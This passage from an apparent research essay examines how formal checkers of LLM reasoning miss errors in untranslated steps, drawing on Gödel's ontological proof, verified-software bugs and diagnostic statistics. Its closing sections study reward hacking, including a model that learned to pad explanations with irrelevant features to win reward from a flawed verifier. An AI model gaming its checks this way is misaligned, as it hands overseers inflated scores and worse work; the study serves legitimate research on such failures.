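Each result is correct for its own graph. DoVerifier cannot determine which graph matches the city, and He and colleagues allow for graphs generated by a language model. If the model left out how the city chose the streets, it will probably draw the graph with one arrow, and S3 will pass. Data can sometimes refute a graph, because a missing arrow implies that some variables should be unrelated under certain conditions. But the one-arrow graph has only two variables, joined by an arrow, so no data about L and D alone could refute it.

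Some translators use the wording of a causal claim without modelling causes. Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* describes ValidArgLLM, a system designed mainly for checking medical answers. The system divides sentences into main points and supporting material, then weights them according to how the text connects them. For a causal connection, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.2. "Injuries fell because the city lowered the limit" and "injuries fell because roadworks diverted traffic" would therefore get the same weights, even though only one of them may be true.

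The system did improve error detection in Galitsky's tests. On 1,000 medical questions and answers, GPT-5 alone had an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms) of 0.61, while the full system scored 0.80. However, Galitsky created the errors by adding randomly chosen details that were incompatible with the rest of the answer. An answer with a plausible but wrong cause need not contain any incompatible details, so we can infer little from these results about steps like S3.

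### Evaluative steps

S5 compares injuries with delay, so a faithful formal version needs a common unit or some other rule for weighing one against the other. Without such a rule, a translator can just assume S5 as a premise and derive S6.

A better approach is to calculate how much an avoided injury would have to be worth for S5 to be true. If an hour of a driver's time is worth €10, the calculation is:

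- 200,000 trips × 40 seconds ≈ 2,222 hours a day
- 2,222 hours × 365 days ≈ 811,000 hours a year
- 811,000 hours × €10 ≈ €8.1 million a year
- €8.1 million ÷ 200 injuries ≈ €40,600 per injury

On these figures, the benefit outweighs the delay if an avoided injury is worth more than about €40,600. A formal critic can check every line, and the council now has a specific question to debate. But the break-even figure is only as good as the numbers that go into it:

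| Value of an hour | Break-even if the limit prevents 200 injuries | Break-even if it prevents 100 |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | €20,300 | €40,600 |
| €10 | €40,600 | €81,100 |
| €20 | €81,100 | €162,200 |

The last column applies if half of the original fall was regression to the mean. The limit then prevented 15 injuries on the pilot streets instead of 30, which by the memo's method means 100 across the city instead of 200, so the break-even figure doubles. (It would be fairer to compare the 15 with the 105 injuries expected in a normal year. That gives a reduction of 14% and a break-even figure of about €71,000.) The arithmetic is right in all three cases, but a council that values an avoided injury at €60,000 would adopt the limit on the memo's figures and reject it on either corrected version.

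The calculation also contains value judgements that are easy to miss. It assumes that 90 delays of 40 seconds are as bad as one delay of an hour. Someone could reasonably object that drivers barely notice 40 seconds, so most of the €8.1 million is a cost nobody feels. It also treats all injuries alike, although 200 sprains are very different from 190 sprains and ten deaths. It leaves out who gains and who loses, which may matter if most of the injured are pedestrians. A program could include separate prices for each kind of injury and each group of people, but somebody would have to choose them.

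"Should" in S6 creates a further problem. One of Galitsky's examples is "The patient must immediately start a course of antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia." In the formal version, a patient diagnosed with bacterial pneumonia starts antibiotics. This drops "immediately" and turns "must" into a strict rule, which allows no exceptions, even for a patient who refuses treatment.

The rule in S6 would have the same defect. Suppose the lower limit and a set of new crossings would each be worth their cost, but the city can afford only one. A strict rule requires the city to adopt both. *Defeasible* rules, which hold unless something overrides them, are designed for cases like this. ValidArgLLM includes them, but it uses them for supporting material and makes the main point strict. In the memo, the main point is the recommendation, where exceptions matter most.

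### True statements that mislead

An argument can also mislead even when all its sentences are true and all its inferences are valid. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that systems that accept a claim if it follows logically from verified facts will accept many misleading claims, because readers regularly infer things that do not follow.

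Their examples all start from one verified fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10%:

| Logical move | Claim that follows | What readers tend to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Add an alternative with "or" | Tariffs will go up for France or some other European countries | Other countries might face the increase |
| Repeat the fact with "and" | Tariffs for France will go up, and tariffs for France will go up | There will be two increases |
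| Add an irrelevant condition | If interest rates don't fall, the tariffs will go up | If interest rates fall, they won't |
| Start from a false condition | If the tariffs don't go up, French goods will flood the market | If they go up, there will be no flood |
| Weaken the fact to a possibility | The tariffs may go up | They may not |

In the first row, let F stand for "tariffs for France will go up 10%" and E for "tariffs for some other European countries will go up 10%". The system is given only the fact that F is true. An "or" statement is true whenever at least one of its parts is true, so "F or E" follows from F whether or not E is true, and the system marks the claim as supported. But according to the psychological theory that Chan and colleagues rely on, people who hear "F or E" assume that each is possible unless they know otherwise. They will conclude that other countries might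 face higher tariffs, though F gives them no reason to think so.

Chan and colleagues note that readers often take "and" to imply order or cause, as in "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers will likewise take "The city lowered the limit and injuries fell by 25%" to mean that the limit caused the fall, even though reversing the sentence's two halves makes no logical difference. The memo's figures confirm both halves. If the memo reported the facts with this sentence and omitted S3, its coverage would rise from three steps out of six to three out of five, but many readers would still form the same causal belief.

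As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose *claim expansion*. A language model lists the inferences that people would probably draw from a claim, including illogical ones. The system tries to verify each inference and scores the claim by the proportion it can verify. For the sentence about the limit, the model might list the inferences that the limit came before the fall, that it caused the fall, that injuries will stay lower, and that other streets would see the same fall. If the system could verify only the first, the score would be 0.25. The causal claim would then be among the things to check again, although the system still could not determine whether it was true.

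They also answer three objections. The first is that designers could add another criterion to logical soundness. They reply that if a claim has to pass both tests, the system will reject many reasonable claims. For instance, most people would accept that if the Fed may raise interest rates, it may also not raise them, but this does not follow logically. If the system rejects only claims that fail both tests, it will accept every claim in the table.

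The second objection is that compound statements are not worth worrying about, because people who spread misinformation prefer simple assertions. The paper's reply is that automated systems could learn to write compound statements that pass logical filters. The third objection is that users could read the derivation and decide for themselves. The reply is that probably few users would do this or notice the problem, and those who asked a language model to read it for them would again be relying on a model's judgement.

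Their first answer also creates a problem for claim expansion. The system still checks the expanded inferences by formal logic, so a reasonable inference that does not logically follow will lower a claim's score. "The Fed may raise interest rates" would lose points because readers infer that it may not. A lower score is less severe than a rejection, but somebody still has to decide what score is acceptable. Chan and colleagues argue for the method without reporting an experiment, so it is unclear how often it would flag misleading claims or how many honest ones it would penalize.

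### Gödel's ontological argument

The logician Kurt Gödel left an argument for the existence of God that researchers have now checked by machine many times. It shows what formal checking can achieve when the central term of an argument is itself undefined. In the version by Dana Scott, another logician, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
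2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. It follows that something could have any given positive property.
4. A God-like being has all positive properties, and being God-like is itself positive. So a God-like being is possible.
5. Positive properties are necessarily positive, and necessary existence is one of them.
6. Therefore a God-like being necessarily exists.

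In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013), Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Scott's version of the proof into a formal language. Two automatic provers derived the theorems, and a separate program confirmed the axioms were consistent. The pair then formalized the argument in two other proof assistants. They also found that the conclusion needs only a fairly weak modal logic (a logic of possibility and necessity), although critics had questioned the argument for relying on a stronger one.

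Gödel's own axioms are inconsistent. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that nobody noticed this from the early 1970s until 2013, when the prover Leo-II detected it. The inconsistency comes from Gödel's definition of an essence. Scott defines an essence of a thing as a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. Gödel's definition left out the condition that the thing has the property.

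Without that condition, an impossible property, such as being different from oneself, is an essence of everything. Nothing could have it, so it is trivially true that anything with it would have every other property. Gödel defined necessary existence so that a thing exists necessarily only if something must have each of its essences. Since nothing can be different from itself, nothing can exist necessarily. Yet necessary existence is a positive property, so by the third step above something could have it, which is a contradiction. A full proof also has to cover some technical cases.

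A valid proof of God's existence from these contradictory axioms gives no reason to believe that God exists. A formal critic discovered the contradiction, an important flaw in the premises, without any information about what "positive" means.

Provers can also derive consequences that make people doubt an axiom. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an essay in the journal *Zygon*, describes one such result, modal collapse. Scott's axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, so if it rained in Berlin yesterday, it had to rain. Some philosophers have changed the axioms to avoid this.

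Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, has since repeated the whole analysis in Lean with the help of Claude, a language model. He did not have to trust Claude, because a program compared 548 statements with the earlier formal versions and found them all identical, and Lean's kernel checked the proofs. The comparison was possible because the originals, unlike the memo, were already in a formal language.

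This work doesn't settle which properties are positive. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo note that Gödel did not discuss the question at length and instead gave a few debatable axioms that positive properties should satisfy. In the formal version, "positive" is an undefined symbol, just like DelayIsModest. An example in Benzmüller's collection turns the assumptions about positive properties into assumptions about *non-positive* ones, and Lean then accepts an equally valid proof that an evil being, one with all the non-positive properties, necessarily exists. Any reason to prefer the first proof to the second must come from outside the logic.

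Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote in 2013 that critical discussion of the concepts and axioms "remains a human responsibility". A Freie Universität Berlin press release from the same year, *Independent Confirmation for Gödel's "Proof" of Existence of God*, also separated whether the reasoning was correct from whether the assumptions were acceptable. It left the second question to philosophy and theology, and added that the existence of God "of course remains unanswered".

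Several headlines were less careful. *Die Welt* used the headline "Scientists Prove Existence of God", according to Knight's *Der Spiegel* article *Holy Logic* (2013). Knight's own headline put "prove" in quotation marks, and he explained that the researchers had proved a theorem of Gödel's. UPI's headline, *Researchers say they used MacBook to prove Goedel's God theorem* (2013), kept the word "theorem". The Christian Post put a question mark in its headline, *Scientists Prove God Exists?*, but its first sentence reported that two scientists "have declared they have proved the existence of God". Benzmüller later wrote that many media reports had "only moderate success" in explaining what he and his colleague had and had not achieved.

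The researchers' side also made some loose statements. The abstract of *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2014) includes the sentence "From Gödel's premises, the computer proved: necessarily, there exists God." This is accurate if readers notice the qualifier "From Gödel's premises." The press release wrongly stated that the computer had confirmed the consistency of Gödel's basic assumptions, when it had confirmed the consistency of Scott's. Two months earlier, the researchers had reported that the axioms would be inconsistent without the condition that Gödel omitted.

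The confusion persisted in later coverage. Scientific American's *Can God Be Proved Mathematically?* said that Gödel's inferences "are all correct" and that computers had proved this, but did not mention the inconsistency. It did point out that Gödel never explained in detail what a positive property is, and that logicians have constructed cases in which more than 700 different beings count as divine under his definition.

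## Why surviving errors concentrate in unchecked steps

A prover could find the flaw in Gödel's axioms because they contradicted each other. The weaknesses in S3, S4 and S5 of the speed-limit memo involve no contradiction, so they remain after the critic's check. As the critic catches more errors in the other steps, a larger share of the surviving errors is in steps like these. This happens even if nobody tries to fool the critic or trains the model against it.

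### A ten-step argument

Suppose an argument has ten steps. Six are checkable, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and four are uncheckable, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. Errors are independent. The critic finds 90% of the errors in the checkable steps and raises no false alarms, and the model corrects every error the critic finds without changing anything else.

| | Before the check | After the check |
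|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in the six checkable steps | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Expected errors in the remainder | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Remainder's share of the errors | 57% | 93% |
| Chance that the argument has no errors | 48% | 64% |

The last row multiplies the chances that each step is right: 0.95⁶ × 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.48 before the check and 0.995⁶ × 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.64 after it. A perfect critic would raise the first factor to 1 but leave the second unchanged, so the product would be 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66.

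The check was worth doing because it removed 39% of all the errors, but improving this critic further would help little. Raising its detection rate from 90% to 100% would add only two percentage points to the chance of an error-free argument. A human reviewer could add as much by catching just 7% of the errors in the unchecked steps, and catching half of them would raise the chance from 64% to 79%.

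For the general case, let C be the expected number of errors in the checkable steps, R the expected number in the remainder, and d the fraction of checkable errors that the critic finds. After correction,

remainder's share = R / (R + (1 − d)C).

Before the check, the odds that an error lies in the remainder are R to C, and the critic multiplies them by 1/(1 − d). Detection of 90% raises them from 4:3 to 40:3, and detection of 99% makes them a hundred times as high. Even if all ten steps had the same 5% error rate, 90% detection would raise the remainder's share of the errors from 40% to 87%.

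### When errors come together

Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions, since a model that misunderstands a question is likely to get several steps wrong. Suppose half of all arguments are careful, with error rates of 1% in the checkable steps and 2% in the remainder, and half are careless, with rates of 9% and 18%. The average rates are still 5% and 10%, so the expected number of errors is unchanged, and checking still raises the remainder's share of them from 57% to 93%. But the errors now cluster in fewer arguments, so more arguments are error-free. Checking raises the chance of an error-free argument from 56% to 67%, and could raise it to at most 69%.

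The critic's findings also become informative about steps it never checked. If it finds at least one error, the argument is probably careless, and its unchecked steps contain 0.64 errors on average. If it finds none, the average is 0.33. With independent errors, the average would be 0.40 whatever the critic found. A developer who discards arguments with a detected error, instead of correcting them, will therefore have fewer errors in the unchecked steps. Even then, those steps will contain 93% of the surviving errors.

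One error can also cause another. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with versions containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors in this history, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before answering did not.

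In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) also altered earlier parts of long answers to tasks such as matrix multiplication. They found that errors spread to later parts, and that the correctness of everything written so far mattered more than the correctness of the most recent text.

If errors in the memo spread like this, a critic that corrects steps while the model is still writing could improve the remainder too. Suppose the remainder's error rate is 8% when all six checkable steps are right and about 16% when at least one is wrong, which averages about 10%. With the critic, the expected number of errors in the remainder falls from 0.40 to 0.33, the opposite of displacement. But the experiments used tasks where all the steps are similar, and neither shows that a wrong sum makes a model worse at judging causes.

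### Bugs in verified software

The closest natural experiments come from software, where researchers have searched for bugs in several programs with machine-checked proofs of part of their code.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a chip. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers for the language C. Their tool, Csmith, writes random programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once.

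In other compilers, many of these bugs were in the middle end, the stage that rewrites a program to make it faster. It accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC and 75 of the 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. They found no such bugs in CompCert, where proofs cover this stage. Leaving aside a handful of crashes, they describe eight bugs in CompCert:

- Six were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified stages. One of these produced code in which −1 was not less than or equal to 1.
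- Two came from the proof's description of the PowerPC chip, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. Another program caught the oversized numbers before they could do harm.

If CompCert's bugs had been distributed across the compiler as LLVM's were, the chance of finding none of the eight in the middle end would have been about 2%. Csmith was also designed to find middle-end bugs, so it should have found them if they were common. This is good evidence that the proofs removed errors from the part they covered. CompCert's main developer later extended the proofs to some of the rules that the front end had got wrong, and testing that used six years of computing time then found no wrong code in the new version.

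Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Proofs covered the protocols, which are the rules the computers follow to stay in agreement. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols:

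| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the protocol to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that requests always arrive in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A test meant to catch inconsistent data could never fail |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

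The absence of protocol bugs in the verified prototypes is weaker evidence than it looks. Fonseca and colleagues also examined 555 known bugs in four unverified systems, and only 12 of those, about 2%, were in the protocols. At that rate, a sample of 16 bugs would include no protocol bugs about 70% of the time, even if the proofs had achieved nothing. But most of the 555 were in storage and management features that the verified prototypes largely lacked. Among bugs in communication, recovery, logging and protocols, 12 of 58, or 21%, were in the protocols. At that higher rate, the chance that all 11 bugs in the connecting code and protocols would fall in the connecting code is about 8%. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the counts directly, because the systems and search methods were very different. Their results are consistent with surviving errors concentrating in unchecked steps,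 but they are weaker evidence for it than the CompCert results.

A more recent case involves code that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend spent testing lean-zip, a file-compression program. The blogger removed the proofs so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't know the code had any, and the agent ran the program on over 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads ZIP files and a serious memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run.

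These bugs resemble some of the problems in the memo. CompCert's front end does something rather like autoformalization, and an incomplete description of a chip is like a missing premise. But in the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the connecting code, specifications and tools that contained the bugs typically came to only a few hundred lines. The unchecked part of the memo includes half its steps, and the recommendation depends mostly on those steps.

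Software bugs are also easier to find and fix than errors in the remainder of an argument. Yang and colleagues could find a wrong answer by comparing the outputs of several compilers, and CompCert's developer could then extend the proofs. Nobody can run S5 to see whether the benefit outweighs the delay. Asking several models about S3 would help only if they didn't all miss the same error. Errors in the remainder are therefore likely to survive longer than bugs in unverified code.

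### A critic's accuracy on the steps it translated

Concentration also affects how accurate a critic appears to be. The critic in the ten-step example finds 90% of errors if its developers count only those in the steps it translated, but 39% if they count every error in the argument. An argument that passes has about a 97% chance of having no errors in its checkable steps, but only a 64% chance of having none at all.

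Medical researchers call a closely related mistake *partial verification bias*. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable test, called the gold standard. The gold standard is often invasive, so doctors may give it mainly to patients whose first test was positive. If the first test wrongly clears a sick patient who never gets the gold standard, the error isn't counted. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that this bias makes a test's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) look too high and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) look too low.

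The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a heart scan that appeared to have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13%. After a statistical correction, the figures were 65% and 67%.

A formal critic's developers would make the same mistake if they asked people to review only the steps it flagged. The reviewers would find its false alarms but miss the errors it passed or never translated.

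Leaving out untranslated steps is like leaving out unreadable scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (Gallo, Campanile and colleagues, 2025) compared a type of heart scan with the gold standard in 95 patients. Doctors could read 67 of the scans, and 57 of those gave the right answer, an accuracy of 85%. When the researchers included the 28 unreadable scans and treated them as positive, accuracy fell to 67%, because only seven of those patients had a blocked artery. Patients with unreadable scans were no more likely to have a blockage than the rest (25% compared with 30%), but excluding them still made the scan look far more accurate than it would be for a new patient.

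In both analyses, 97% of patients with a readable, negative scan had no blockage, so a negative scan was equally reassuring under either method. Likewise, if the critic translated S2 faithfully and proved it, that result holds even though the critic reported nothing about S3. But it is a mistake to treat the accuracy on steps like S2 as the accuracy on the whole memo.

The review of radiology studies recommends a stricter rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts every unclear result as wrong. By this rule, Gallo and colleagues' scan would be 60% accurate. The critic in the ten-step example would also score about 60%, because it is 99.5% accurate on the six steps it translates and so gives the right verdict on an average of 5.97 steps out of ten. The rule may be too harsh on a critic that reports what it could not translate, since "undecided" is a more useful answer than a false pass.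 But published figures are often too generous, like the coverage figure of Ospanov and colleagues, which left out steps that failed to translate.

Statistics can only partly repair the problem. The standard correction for partial verification bias uses patients who received the gold-standard test to estimate what it would have shown in those who didn't. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that such corrections fail when researchers have observed few missed cases. If a formal critic's developers never grade the steps it could not translate, they have observed no missed errors there. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* suggests giving the gold-standard test to a random sample of all participants. For a formal critic, this would mean asking people to grade a random sample of all steps, including untranslated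 ones.

### Telling concentration from displacement

A high share of surviving errors in the unchecked steps does not show that the critic caused any of them. The table below continues the ten-step example and adds one case in which checking leads the model to make more errors in the unchecked steps, and another in which correcting early steps improves later ones.

| Case | Errors in checkable steps | Errors in the remainder | Remainder's share |
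|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.30 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Concentration only | 0.03 | 0.40 | 93% |
| Concentration with displacement | 0.03 | 0.50 | 94% |
| Concentration with improvement | 0.03 | 0.33 | 92% |

The share is almost the same in the last three rows, so researchers cannot distinguish these rows by looking only at where the surviving errors are. They have to compare the remainder's error *rate* with and without the critic. Here it is 10% without the critic, and 10%, 12.5% or about 8% with it.

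They could measure this by giving the same questions to the same model under two conditions. In one, the model would know about the critic, receive its verdicts and revise the argument. In the other, the model would not know about the critic, which would run only to identify the remainder by the same rule. Human graders would then mark the errors in the remainder without knowing which condition each argument came from.

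The grading would take a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the remainder's error rate from 10% to 12.5%, researchers would need to grade about 2,500 of its steps in each condition, or 625 arguments, and more if errors cluster within arguments. Larger rises would take far fewer steps to detect. For displacement to cancel the critic's whole benefit, the rate would have to rise from 10% to about 17%, which a study with around 350 steps in each condition could probably detect.

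In the simplest setup, the critic checks a finished argument and the model changes only the flagged steps. Displacement is impossible here because the other steps are the same as they would have been without the check. It can happen only if the model expects the check while writing, rewrites other steps when revising, or was rewarded in training for passing.

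## When training against a partial check moves errors

Training gives a partial check much more influence than a single review does. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a formal critic supplies the score, an error in S2 of the speed-limit memo lowers it, but an error in S3 has no effect. Over thousands of questions, the model might come to make fewer arithmetic errors but more causal ones, or it might make fewer errors of every kind.

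### Dividing effort

The pessimistic prediction has a long history in economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model (1991) describes a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, for example, teachers may neglect skills the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can serve the employer better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure some tasks accurately.

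Suppose a model divides ten units of effort between checked quality, which gets c units, and unchecked quality, which gets u. The true value of its work is √c + √u, so each extra unit spent on either kind of quality adds less than the one before. The reward is √c + w√u, where w is the weight on unchecked quality. The reward is highest when another unit of effort would raise it by the same amount whether spent on checked or unchecked quality, which happens when u = w²c.

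| Weight w | Effort on checked quality | Effort on unchecked quality | True value, √c + √u | Value if both are essential, √(c × u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0.00 |

From the first row to the last, checked quality rises 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, while the true value falls 29%. A developer who watched only checked quality would think training was going well.

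Adding the two qualities assumes that good checked work can make up for bad unchecked work. That is wrong for the memo, because perfect arithmetic doesn't help if roadworks caused the fall in injuries. The last column multiplies the two qualities instead, which raises the loss at w = 0.5 from 5% to 20% and makes the work worthless at w = 0.

For a language model, "effort" could mean space in the answer, time spent reasoning, or the changes that training makes to the model's parameters. None of these is fixed in the way that a worker's day is, and practice on one task can help with another. Suppose the model starts with an even split, and training moves two units of effort from unchecked to checked work. Training also teaches the model skills worth six units on checked work, and a share s of that skill carries over to unchecked work. The effective effort on unchecked work is now

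5 − 2 + 6s.

If s is more than a third, unchecked work improves even though the reward doesn't depend on it. At s = 0.5, its quality rises from 2.24 to 2.45. If nothing carries over, the quality of unchecked work falls to 1.73. The true value of the work as a whole still rises, from 4.47 to 5.34, because the checked part improves so much. So displacement can occur even when training makes the model better overall.

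How much skill carries over has to be measured, and it probably differs from step to step. A model that learns to state its premises for a prover may also start stating the premises behind S3, but practice at percentages teaches it nothing about roadworks.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the result can get when an objective omits something. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

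Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one, so the optimization would not have finished. The bottom row of the table above, where unchecked quality gets no effort, is an example.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's well-being ends up below any level we choose. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate overoptimization with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but include only the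 first two in the objective. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls.

The early rise matters because the theorems describe optimization that runs to completion, whereas developers stop training after a limited number of steps and often penalize a model for moving far from its starting behavior. A model may also start well short of the point where improving one quality requires sacrificing another. The size of the loss also depends on how bad the omitted attributes can get. In the ten-unit example, unchecked quality can't fall below zero, so the loss of true value stops at 29%.

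These results therefore show where unlimited optimization leads, but they don't predict what 150 or 2,000 steps of training will do to a particular model. They also assume that the objective doesn't depend at all on the omitted attributes. A formal critic might be indirectly sensitive to those attributes, for instance if careless causal reasoning tends to come with contradictions that a solver can detect.

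Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first prevents the robot from changing the omitted attributes. The second keeps updating the objective to cover whatever the person would currently gain most from improving. When effort is split eight to two, for example, another unit of effort on unchecked quality is worth twice as much as another unit on checked quality, so the person should start rewarding unchecked quality. In their model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. But the person has to be able to see the omitted attribute and reward it, which for the memo means that someone has to grade S3.

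### Seven flawed verifiers

Harm from training against a flawed check is usually hard to detect because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by choosing a task where a program can compute that quality. They trained a small language model to explain the decisions of access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each policy uses ten features, such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data, with 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to go through them all.

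The program can therefore find every *minimal sufficient reason* for a decision. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would stop doing so if any one of them were missing. An explanation's true score depends on two measures. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the share of one such reason that the explanation covers. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, or 0.375, which gives a combined score of

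2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

After learning from example explanations, the model, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.731 on policies it had never seen. Arunkumar and colleagues then trained copies of it for 150 steps, each with rewards from a different verifier. The exact verifier also scored every explanation, but these scores did not affect the training.

| Verifier that supplied the reward | Its flaw | True score after training (two numbers mean two runs) |
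|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons altogether | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | The same, with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | The same, with 30% probability | 0.641 |
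| Coarse | Can't tell certain similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Out of date | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Uses another model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier measures how far the cited features determine the decision. An explanation that cites all ten features gets the maximum score, because together they always determine it. In the first run, this verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with extra features, and the average number it cited during training rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. With the exact reward, the average ended just below four. The padded explanations used fewer words than before, so monitoring length would not have revealed the problem.

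This fits the definition of displacement, since the irrelevant features are errors that the sufficiency verifier doesn't check for, and training against it produced more of them. The cause differs slightly from the one in the multitask model, where the worker neglects unmeasured tasks because they earn nothing. Here, padding earned reward because each extra feature made the cited set more likely to settle the decision.

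A reward for coverage could have a similar effect on the memo. Adding three trivial sums would raise its coverage from 3 of 6 steps to 6 of 9, or 67%. Deleting S4 as well would raise it to 6 of 8, or 75%. The model would get a higher reward for a memo with the same errors and less information about the delay.

The outcome-only verifier caused a different problem. It checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, and the model's explanations nearly always did. This kind of training compares the scores of several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when the scores are all equal, as they were in 137 of the 150 training steps. A reward for correct sums would have the same weakness if the model already got almost every sum right. It would put little pressure on the other steps in the argument, but it would also teach the model very little.

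Other flaws did no clear harm. The out-of-date verifier gave scores far below the true ones, but it still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones, and this training method mostly uses the ranking. The coarse verifier also ranked explanations well, and training against it raised the true score even though it missed some of the distinctions the true score depends on. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit the language-model judge, but the one run they tried ended level with training on the exact reward.

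They also tested each verifier on prepared explanations of known quality. The *selection error* is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. It was 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, no better than a coin toss, and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier. They call a verifier *optimistic* if on average it scores explanations above their true quality. In their first set of runs, the damage roughly followed the formula

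damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal,

where damage is how far the true score ended below the average for the exact reward. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, with a selection error of 0.209 on the training policies and a signal in 54.7% of steps, the formula gives 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204.

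Optimism alone isn't enough to cause harm. The coarse verifier was slightly optimistic too, but its selection error was only 0.036. Damage measures how far a run falls short of one trained with the exact reward, not how far it falls from its starting score. The model trained with the 5% noisy verifier therefore improved from 0.731 to 0.821 despite damage of 0.051. For displacement, the sufficiency run's fall of 0.064 from its starting score is more relevant than its damage of 0.204.

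The size of the damage did not replicate. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training software and repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with various settings, using Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. Damage was positive every time and more than twice its standard error in seven of the ten runs, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. They tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the model's numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference.

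Optimistic verifiers still did more damage per unit of selection error than pessimistic ones, although the ratio was very uncertain. Padding appeared in every sufficiency run. Phi showed almost no damage at first (0.017), but the damage rose to 0.087 after more preparatory training. This may mean a model needs some competence before it can exploit a verifier, though more preparatory training didn't increase the damage in the same way for Qwen.

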